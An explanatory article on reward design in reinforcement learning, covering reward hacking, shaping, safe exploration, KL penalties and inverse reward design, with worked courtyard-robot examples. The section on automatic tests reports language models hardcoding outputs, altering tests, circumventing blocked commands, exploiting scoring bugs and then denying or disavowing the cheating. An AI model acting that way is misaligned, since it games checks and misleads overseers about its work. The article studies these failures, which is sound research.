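# Reward design, exploration and safety in reinforcement learning, and what priors can do about them

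## Rewards, policies and priors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a numerical reward, without being shown the right action. It tries an action, receives a reward, and adjusts so that actions followed by high rewards become more frequent. Programs trained this way have mastered the board game Go and learned to control robots. Developers now use the same method to turn language models, which at first only continue a text, into assistants that answer questions and write code.

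### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning distinguishes the agent, which learns and acts, from the environment it acts on. For example, the agent could be a delivery robot in a courtyard of six squares, with A, B and C in the upper row and D, E and F directly below them. The robot starts at A with a parcel for the door at C. A bed of seedlings covers square B.

The *state* is everything in the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is the robot's square and whether it has delivered the parcel. An *action* is a move of one square up, down, left or right. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, say 10 for the move onto C and 0 for every other move. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action in each state, for instance "at A, go down with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1".

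Adding a rule for how states follow one another gives a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by six items: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the distribution of starting states, the reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier states and actions don't affect which state comes next. For example, how the robot reached E makes no difference to where it can go from E.

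The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the next and so on, the *discounted return* of one run is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the expected return of a policy is the average of G over the runs that the policy can produce. Discounting favours early rewards and, when γ is below 1, keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. With γ = 0.9, the straight route through B earns its 10 on the second move, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The way round through D, E and F earns it on the fourth, for a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return, drives over the seedlings.

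Suppose the designer cares about the seedlings but did not think of them when she wrote the reward function. The function she wrote is a *proxy reward*. Her *intended reward*, the function that would express what she wants, also includes −4 for entering B. Under the intended reward, the straight route is worth 9 − 4 = 5 and the way round is still worth 7.29, so the way round is better, although the proxy reward favours the straight route. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly by the intended one. Here the robot's learning succeeded, because it found the best policy for the reward it received.

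The same parts appear in language model training. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, model this process as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the new token is always added to the end of the text. Every reward is zero until the final token, when the whole response receives one score, so a 500-token response involves 500 actions but only one score. There is no discounting.

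*CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilising this kind of training, describes a second widely used formulation, in which the entire response counts as one action. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the usual training of assistants this way. The prompt comes from a fixed dataset and the response does not determine the next prompt, so there is no equivalent of the robot's movement from square to square. Both formulations give a response the same probability, because the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

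In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the answer. Both scores are proxies for the quality of a response. For example, a program that compares a final number with the answer key gives full marks to a lucky guess.

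### Three difficulties

It is easy to leave something out of a reward, and the omission can be hard to notice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that cleans offices. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for using bleach, because a busy cleaner uses a lot of it, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Bleach use was a sign of cleaning as long as nobody was trying to maximise it. A designer can patch any single fault once she has thought of it, but an agent in a large environment could damage or exploit a great many things, and she would have to think of them all.

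A learner must also find rewarded behaviour before it can learn from it. Until the robot first reaches the door, every reward is zero, so it has no basis for preferring one policy to another. In a courtyard of six squares, random moves will soon reach the door. But if a task requires one particular sequence of twenty moves, with four choices at each, random choice finds it about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. The same problem arises in training language models. In a common method that Han and Hu analyse, the trainer samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and makes the above-average responses more probable. If every response to a hard problem fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

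The remaining difficulty is that exploration can do harm. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, without accounting for danger. More purposeful exploration can be more dangerous, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan gets further with it than one that acts at random. Bad exploration loses a few points in a video game, but it can crash a robot helicopter. Even a perfect reward function does not remove this difficulty, because a learner without prior knowledge learns from a large penalty for crashing only after it has crashed. Later work therefore uses constrained decision processes, which cap a cost separate from the reward.

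Amodei and colleagues list five research problems concerning accident risks: reward hacking, safe exploration, negative side effects, oversight that is too expensive to apply often, and robustness when conditions differ from those of training. They group the problems by where the fault lies. Reward hacking comes from a wrong objective and would persist with perfect learning and unlimited data. Unsafe exploration can happen under a correct objective, because the agent does not yet know enough. Finding the reward in the first place is not a separate item, which makes sense because an agent that learns nothing does little damage. Still, finding the reward, preventing reward hacking and exploring safely are hard to treat separately, because an agent that explores more widely is more likely to find the reward, but also more likely to find the flaw in it or cause damage along the way.

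### Priors

Someone who wants to learn about tigers, Amodei and colleagues remark, can buy a tiger or buy a book about tigers, and it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. A *prior* is what a learner has or assumes before the data of the present task. In statistics it is a probability distribution over hypotheses, and Bayes' rule fixes how evidence changes it:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

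Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about the intended reward: either the seedlings matter (−4 for entering B) or they do not. It starts with a probability of 0.2 that they matter. It then sees a human courier carry a parcel from A to C the long way round. Suppose couriers take the long way 90% of the time if the seedlings matter and 10% of the time if they do not. The probability of the observation is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the probability that the seedlings matter rises to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. If a second courier independently does the same, it rises to about 0.95.

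This changes what the robot should do. If p is the probability that the seedlings matter, the straight route has an expected intended return of 9 − 4p. At p = 0.2 that is 8.2, which beats the 7.29 of the way round. At p = 0.69 it is about 6.2, so the way round is better. A robot that started from p = 0.02 would reach only about 0.16 after the first courier and would still drive through the bed. If it started from p = 0, p would stay at zero whatever the couriers did.

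A *reward prior* is a probability distribution over hypotheses about the reward. Amodei and colleagues suggested one based on the idea that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good. An agent uncertain of its reward should therefore lean towards leaving things alone. Prior knowledge can also concern behaviour. A *policy prior* is a given way of acting, such as the couriers' habit of going round, which the learner can use without knowing why they do it. Prior knowledge can also concern how the environment works, for instance that wheels slip on wet stone.

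Outside statistics, "prior" has a looser sense. In the doctoral thesis *Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Improved Prior Modeling*, Agarwal (2025) counts network architecture, initial parameters and exploration strategy as priors, though none of them need be a probability distribution. Agarwal also writes that strong priors, such as hand-coded rules, reduce the data an agent needs but can keep it from adapting, while weak priors leave it free to adapt but require far more experience.

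A prior can enter the learning as a belief, a starting point, a standing penalty or a fallback, and this choice matters as much as what the prior is about. Evidence changes a belief, like the 0.2 above, at the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. For a starting point, engineers might train the robot to imitate couriers before switching on the proxy reward. The robot begins by going round, but enough training on the proxy reward will bring it back to the straight route. A standing penalty lasts as long as the training does, with the engineers deducting something from the reward whenever the robot departs from the couriers' behaviour. The robot will still learn to depart if doing so earns more reward than the penalty removes. A fallback is a separate policy that takes over under set conditions. Amodei and colleagues describe a helicopter with a hard-coded routine that gains altitude whenever the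 machine comes too close to the ground. They add that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance.

One object can serve in several of these ways. Lambert calls the pretrained language model from which training starts a "strong prior". The usual recipe also penalises the policy for moving away from that model during the rest of training, which makes the model the *base policy*. The base policy differs from the *trusted policy*, which is the behaviour that designers would accept, perhaps careful human conduct. The base policy is often only a learned imitation of that conduct, so staying close to it is reassuring only to the extent that the imitation is good.

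### How far one policy is from another

A penalty on departure needs a measure of departure, and the usual one is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler. For two distributions P and Q over the same actions,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)],

where the sum runs over the actions a. The result is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm its unit is the nat; with the logarithm to base 2 it is the bit.

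At square A, let the base policy go down with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and let the learned policy choose each with probability 0.5. Then

D(learned‖base) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats,

D(base‖learned) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

The order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights. The gap widens as the base policy goes right less often. If it goes right once in a thousand times, D(learned‖base) is about 2.76 nats and D(base‖learned) about 0.69. If it never goes right, the first is infinite and the second is still 0.69. Lambert's formula for the penalised objective uses D(learned‖base), which penalises a policy heavily for doing what the base policy almost never does, but only lightly for giving up a rare habit. For example, a robot that always goes down, and so drops the original base policy's 10% of moves to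 the right, is only 0.11 nats from that policy. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the penalty's purpose as keeping the model away from regions where the learned reward model is unreliable.

All of these figures compare choices at one square. They leave out where the choices lead. For that one needs the *occupancy measure*, the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state and action. A pair that the robot visits at step t contributes (1 − γ)γᵗ, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. (Karwowski and colleagues leave that factor out, so their totals come to 1/(1 − γ).) For the two routes across the courtyard, with γ = 0.9:

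| State and action | Straight through B | Round by D, E and F |
|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.1 | 0 |
| A, down | 0 | 0.1 |
| B, right | 0.09 | 0 |
| D, right | 0 | 0.09 |
| E, right | 0 | 0.081 |
| F, up | 0 | 0.0729 |
| Parcel delivered | 0.81 | 0.6561 |

The expected return is the sum of each share times its reward, divided by 1 − γ. For the straight route, this gives 0.09 × 10 / 0.1 = 9, as before. If the move from A to B has the −4 reward, the same calculation gives 5. Because the expected return is a weighted sum of occupancies, with the rewards as weights, Karwowski and colleagues can turn the search for an optimal policy into a linear programming problem.

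Small differences in action probabilities can produce large differences in occupancy. Suppose the robot patrols the courtyard indefinitely, with γ = 0.99, and a gate leads to a street from which it cannot return. At each step in the courtyard, the robot takes the gate with probability 0.001 under the base policy and 0.01 under the learned policy. The KL divergence at each of these steps is only 0.014 nats, but the share of discounted time spent on the street rises from about 9% to about 50%.

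Experiments can help decide which of the two measures a penalty should use. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared them in several simulated tasks. In two of these, glucose monitoring and pandemic mitigation, penalties on action probabilities did not improve on the base policy's intended reward at any strength tried. Penalties on occupancy can fail too. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) searched in small gridworlds for a penalty weight that would rank a policy trained on the intended reward above both the safe starting policy and the reward-hacking one. In many cases no such weight existed, because any penalty strong enough to suppress the hack also suppressed the real improvement.

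## Why reward functions miss what their designers want

### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

The delivery robot receives 10 points at the door and none anywhere else. Researchers call this kind of reward *sparse*. Sparse rewards tend to be accurate, because a designer can usually recognise a finished task even when she cannot describe every good step towards it. She can still leave out something that matters, such as the seedlings. Sparse rewards are also hard to learn from. A *dense* reward gives points for steps along the way as well, so the robot learns sooner, but it now earns points for something other than delivering parcels.

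Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move that brings the robot closer to the door. Moving from A to B earns 3. Moving back to A loses no points, and the next move to B earns 3 again. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes back and forth forever earns 3 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 3/0.19, or about 15.8. Delivering the parcel by the straight route earns only 3 + 0.9 × (3 + 10) = 14.7, so the best policy under the new reward never delivers the parcel.

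Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They wanted a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal, and in early trials they rewarded it for heading towards the goal without penalising it for heading away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point. OpenAI described a similar case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, not by finishing the race. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to keep hitting them. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

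Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are free of this defect. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, its *potential*. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The agent gains by moving to a state of higher potential, but pays when it moves back. Over a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

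[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After n moves only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, and in a task that ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the bonuses total −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on where the run starts, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

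In the courtyard, let Φ be −3 times the number of moves to the door, so that Φ(A) = −6 and Φ(B) = −3. Moving from A to B now gives a bonus of 3.3, and moving back gives a penalty of 2.4.

| Policy | Delivery reward only | Plus 3 per move closer | Plus potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through B | 9 | 14.7 | 15 |
| Round by D, E and F | 7.29 | 14.6 | 13.29 |
| Back and forth between A and B | 0 | 15.8 | 6 |

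The last column is the first column plus 6 in every row. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment and reward in which adding the bonus changes the best policy. A designer who does not know the environment in advance can therefore safely use only bonuses of this form.

A potential encodes prior knowledge, here that squares near the door are promising. The ideal potential is the highest expected return available from each state. The best move then always earns a shaped reward of exactly zero on average and every other move earns less, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. A bad potential slows learning without changing the goal. But because the theorem preserves the ranking under the designer's original reward, it also preserves that reward's mistakes, and the straight route through the seedlings still comes first.

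### How people write reward functions

Most designers do not use potentials. Knox and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. The 19 included every paper on the subject that they found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue. They applied eight sanity checks and found widespread flaws.

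One check is whether the reward function ranks outcomes as people do. Nearly everyone would prefer a car that never leaves its parking space to one that crashes halfway to its destination, but several of the published functions gave the crash a higher return, because the points for progress outweighed the penalty for the collision. Another check is how much risk the reward function allows. If a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −90, driving has the higher expected return as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. A penalty of −90 may look severe in the code, and the designer has to work out the odds to see what it implies. Other checks look for loopholes, missing considerations and unsafe shaping. Many of the driving rewards contained hints about good driving, such as a penalty for straying from the centre of the lane, and these hints were not potential-based.

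Knox and colleagues also count trial-and-error design as a warning sign. In this very common practice, the designer writes a reward, trains an agent, looks at the result and adjusts the numbers. Computational experiments in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that designers can overfit a reward function to a learning algorithm and its settings, so the function that works best with one algorithm can do worse than other reward functions with another algorithm. The researchers also found overfitting when they observed experienced practitioners designing rewards.

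The practitioners also made a mistake unrelated to the algorithm. They tended to assign points according to how good each situation was in itself, whereas a learning algorithm maximises the sum of the points over time. In the test task, an agent in a small grid had to eat as often as possible but could eat only when it was not thirsty, with food and water in different places. If a hungry agent gets enough credit for having drunk, which seems natural to reward, it can stay beside the water and collect that credit indefinitely without ever eating. This is the same error as rewarding the robot for each move towards the door.

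### What no proxy can guarantee

More careful designers could avoid many of these faults, but it is less clear whether they could write a proxy that leaves out some of what they want and is still safe to maximise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected return under the intended reward.

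Suppose that entering B does damage worth 1 point instead of 4. The intended return is then 9 − 1 = 8 for the straight route and 7.29 for the way round, so the proxy and the intended reward rank the two routes in the same order. If the robot could choose only between these two policies, the proxy would be unhackable. But suppose a third policy is available, in which the robot enters B, then continues right with probability 0.1 and turns down towards E with probability 0.9. If it turns down, it reaches the door on the fourth move, the same as going round. This policy's proxy return is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 7.29 = 7.46, and its intended return is 6.46. Switching to it from the way round raises the proxy return but lowers the intended one, so the proxy is now hackable.

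Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions always rank some pair of policies in opposite order, unless they rank all policies identically or one function is constant, meaning that all policies earn the same. This follows because expected return is a weighted sum of occupancies. If each occupancy is one coordinate of a space, a reward function is a direction in which return increases. When two functions have different directions, some small step raises return under one and lowers it under the other. Such a step is always possible from a policy that gives every action some probability.

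This strict standard makes the theorem less alarming, because it counts any pair of policies, including pairs that no training run would produce. In the example, the straight route maximises both the proxy and the intended reward, so full optimisation would do no harm. *Correlated Proxies* uses a more practical test, which counts reward hacking only when optimising the proxy gives a lower intended reward than the base policy had. Skalse and colleagues also show that non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist for finite sets of policies. Still, they found that a designer usually cannot leave out some terms or blur some fine distinctions and get a harmless reward.

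### What no reward can express

In the cases so far, the designer left something out, but even a designer who knows exactly what she wants cannot always express it as a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. For each of the three, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

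A robot that patrols between two doorways can illustrate this. At each doorway it passes on the left or on the right, and either way it goes on to the other doorway. The designer does not mind which side it uses as long as it uses the same side at both, so that people know what to expect. The return of a policy is then one amount for its choice at the first doorway plus another for its choice at the second. It follows that

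return(left, left) + return(right, right) = return(left, right) + return(right, left),

because both sides add up the same four amounts. So the two acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks.

The designer can fix this by adding the side the robot used last to the state and rewarding the robot for using that side again. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel and colleagues later resolved a counterexample through a simple procedure for constructing states. Another counterexample involves two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. Someone may well prefer a robot that would stop for a child to one that would not, even if no child ever enters the courtyard. No Markov reward can distinguish the two robots, because they produce the same experience. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats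 this preference as violating its assumption of indifference between policies that lead to the same outcomes.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) finds similar limits for tasks with several objectives, risk-averse tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. In practice, these limits matter less than designers' omissions. Abel and colleagues gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does, but the algorithms need a full statement of which policies or outcomes the designer prefers, and designers rarely have one.

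### Stronger agents and sudden drops

A faulty reward can go unnoticed for a long time if the agent is too weak to exploit it. Pan and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments, trained agents of varying capability on each, and scored the agents on the intended reward, which they had also written down.

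There were three kinds of fault. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right considerations but in the wrong proportions, such as giving smooth driving too little weight relative to travel time. In an *ontological* fault, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. In a fault of *scope*, the proxy measures the right thing over too small a domain, such as traffic on only some of the roads.

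One environment was a motorway with a slip road, where the agent controlled some of the cars among human drivers. The intended reward was short journey times and the proxy was high average speed. Higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. But suppose twenty cars are all travelling at 20 metres per second. If two of them stop on the slip road and the other eighteen speed up to 25, the average rises to 22.5, while anyone waiting on the slip road never finishes their journey. More capable agents learned to block the slip road in this way, whereas less capable ones learned to merge.

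In five of the nine cases, the intended reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of these, a small increase in capability sharply changed the agents' behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. An abrupt change makes sense if the exploit requires a skill that weaker agents lack. Until agents acquire that skill, the proxy and the intended reward rise together, so a designer watching both has no reason to expect the drop. Testing a reward function on a weak agent is therefore poor evidence of how a strong agent will behave. These agents were small networks in simulators, but the same problem has since appeared in language models, which are much larger.

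### Rewards from automatic tests

When developers use RLVR to train a language model to write code, automatic tests often check the code. This reward is sparse and needs no shaping, but it is less exact than it looks. The tests cover a limited number of inputs, which is a fault of scope, and they run on a computer that the model may be able to change. A model can write the expected outputs into its program, alter the tests or look for a published solution.

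Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, sorted past incidents of this kind into eight recurring flaws and built BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to search benchmarks for them. Training can reinforce the use of such flaws. As evidence, Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a report from the developers of the Qwen models that when they blocked some commands for accessing GitHub, their agents tried to get around the block with others.

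In these cases, unlike that of the courtyard robot, which had no means of knowing that the seedlings mattered, the language models usually know what the user wants. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked about them. Telling them what was wanted did little to stop this. In a table that Rogero reproduces from METR, a model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts under the original prompt, 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the designer had probably intended. So it is not enough for a model to know the intended reward if training has rewarded it for something else.

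Measurements from 2026 found the same behaviour in newer models. In July the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat in at least some of its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute counts an action as cheating if it serves the task's goal but is out of scope or explicitly forbidden. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When asked afterwards, the models often did not admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

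Cheating also distorts measurements of what models can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks, solves four honestly, passes three by cheating and fails three. Its success rate is 70% if the cheated passes count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 57% if the evaluator discards them, so whether eight hours is within its horizon depends on how the evaluator treats cheating. METR faced this choice with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in that set-up, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Rogero reports that METR did not regard the results as a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

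The studies Rogero compares disagree on whether models cheat more as they improve. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, with OpenAI's GPT models as an exception. Results on ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern, but with Claude models as the exception, while on SpecBench more capable models cheated less. Part of the disagreement may come from detection, since human inspectors and language-model judges can both miss a hack or see one where there is none. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on either by planting hacks in its tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses them.

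The best recent evidence that some of the newest models cheat less is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, against 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

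The differences between developers are too large to be noise, but smaller differences may be noise, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker compares models on one set of tests and does not follow a trend over time. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, and says it pays for the public tests itself. It also sells evaluations to developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*.

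The low scores do not contradict the figures from METR and the AI Security Institute, which concern earlier models and different tasks. Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary jobs, most of which an agent can presumably finish honestly. A model that rarely cheats on such jobs may cheat much more often when it cannot do the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby metadata. Some models that did not cheat on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments with hackable training tasks suggest that cheating may also spread beyond the tests.

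## Inferring the intended reward from a prior and evidence

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

People usually act on what they want even when they cannot write it down. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward function from their behaviour, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever a courier does. Early methods used a rule to choose one function, for instance by picking the function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir instead gave every candidate a probability.

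Their method needs a reward prior and a likelihood, which is the probability of each action given a reward function. The earlier courtyard example simply supposed that couriers take the long way 90% of the time if the seedlings matter. Ramachandran and Amir derive such figures from the reward itself. Let Q*(s, a, R) be the expected return, under reward function R, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Then

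P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(α Q*(s, b, R)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. The number α expresses confidence in the person's competence. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, and as α grows the person almost always picks the best one. Researchers call such a person *Boltzmann-rational*. The model assumes that she is trying to maximise her reward and that her policy doesn't change over time, so the likelihoods of separate choices multiply.

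Take the robot's two hypotheses again, with a prior probability of 0.2 that the seedlings matter, and suppose it sees a courier at A go down. With α = 1:

| Hypothesis | Q* of going right | Q* of going down | Probability of going down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedlings matter (−4 at B) | 5 | 7.29 | 0.91 |
| Seedlings do not matter | 9 | 7.29 | 0.15 |

The posterior probability that they matter is 0.2 × 0.91 / (0.2 × 0.91 + 0.8 × 0.15), or about 0.60. This result depends heavily on α. If the robot thinks couriers choose almost at random (α = 0.1), the same observation raises the probability only from 0.2 to 0.23. If it thinks couriers hardly ever err (α = 10), one step by one courier makes the same conclusion practically certain.

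The prior can encode knowledge about the type of task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a distribution centred on zero when most states probably have negligible rewards, and one with peaks at both ends of the range when a few states are goals. For adventure games, they built a prior in which similar states tend to have similar rewards, since whether some door is locked doesn't change the value of picking up the treasure.

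They also proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal policy for the average reward function, with each candidate weighted by its posterior probability. At a probability of 0.60, the average penalty for entering B is 2.4 and the straight route is worth 6.6, so the robot goes round. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, where the demonstrators were imperfect learners or planners with limited foresight, the method recovered both rewards and policies substantially better than an earlier non-Bayesian algorithm. However, averaging makes the robot treat a 20% chance of −4 the same as a certain −0.8, although a designer might not.

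### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to the reward function that the designer writes. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function contains no penalty for it. A robot that follows the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. A robot using *inverse reward design* infers what Alice could have wanted, given that she wrote the function with only dirt paths and grass in mind.

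The return of a trajectory ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts its features, such as squares of each terrain, and w gives each feature a weight. If w̃ is the proxy that Alice wrote and w her intended weights, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β E[w·φ(ξ)]),

where the average is over the trajectories that a robot trained on w̃ would follow in the training environment. In words, Alice probably wrote a proxy that produces good behaviour in the places she had in mind. The number β stands for her skill, as α did for the couriers.

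How much the robot learns from the designer's reward depends on the training environment she had in mind. Suppose she could have written either 0 or −4 for entering the seedlings, and she wrote 0. If she was thinking of a courtyard with seedlings at B, writing 0 sends the robot straight through them, which is worth 5 if the seedlings matter and 9 if they do not. Writing −4 sends it around them, which is worth 7.29 in either case. With β = 1, she writes 0 with probability 0.09 if the seedlings matter and 0.85 if they do not, so the robot's probability that they matter falls from 0.2 to about 0.03. But if she didn't think of seedlings and pictured a courtyard without them, both proxies produce the same behaviour there. She is then equally likely to write either, so the probability stays at 0.2.

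So on anything missing from the training environment, the posterior equals the prior. Uncertainty about lava survives, but it doesn't by itself keep the robot out. At 0.2 the straight route still has the higher expected return. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore dropped the average. Their robot draws a sample of weights from the posterior and picks the trajectory whose return is highest under the worst weights in the sample:

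ξ* = argmax over ξ of [min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ)].

In the courtyard, the worst case is 5 for the straight route and 7.29 for the way round, so the robot goes round.

The experiments used a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. Robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. In a variant that imitated reward hacking, the robot had two sets of sensors that always agreed during training. During testing, lava looked like grass to one set and like the target to the other. The literal robot could head for the lava squares, while the cautious one went to a target on which both sets agreed.

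In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still helped, but it did worse when the proxy was based on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as target. All of these experiments used small simulated worlds and simulated designers. The calculation also takes a lot of computing, because the robot must compare Alice's proxy with the others she might have written and solve a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it, in one version by treating the proxy as though it were a set of demonstrations.

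### Preferences from the state of the world

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm on Amodei and colleagues' idea that the world already largely suits people. For example, a robot enters a room where a person has been living and sees an unbroken vase in the middle. The person probably cares about the vase, because otherwise it would probably be broken by now.

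The likelihood of the observed state s₀ under a reward function R is

P(s₀ | R) = Σ P(τ | R),

where the sum runs over every past trajectory τ that ends in s₀, and a Boltzmann-style model of the person supplies each term. The robot has in effect to simulate the past. Suppose it finds the seedlings at B intact and knows that couriers have crossed from A to C three times, each going round with probability 0.9 if the seedlings matter and 0.1 if not. The bed survives with probability 0.729 in one case and 0.001 in the other. The robot's 0.2 rises to above 0.99 without its having seen a single courier.

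Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others in small gridworlds. One followed the written reward alone, one penalised any change from the initial state, and one penalised actions that made states unreachable. In the train test, a toy train kept moving by itself and the robot had to avoid stepping on it. In the apple test, the written reward was zero, and a basket holding two apples was the only sign that the person wanted apples picked. In the battery test, the robot had to use up a battery to keep the train running, although the train was not part of the written reward.

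| Test | Written reward alone | Penalty on change | Penalty on unreachable states | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
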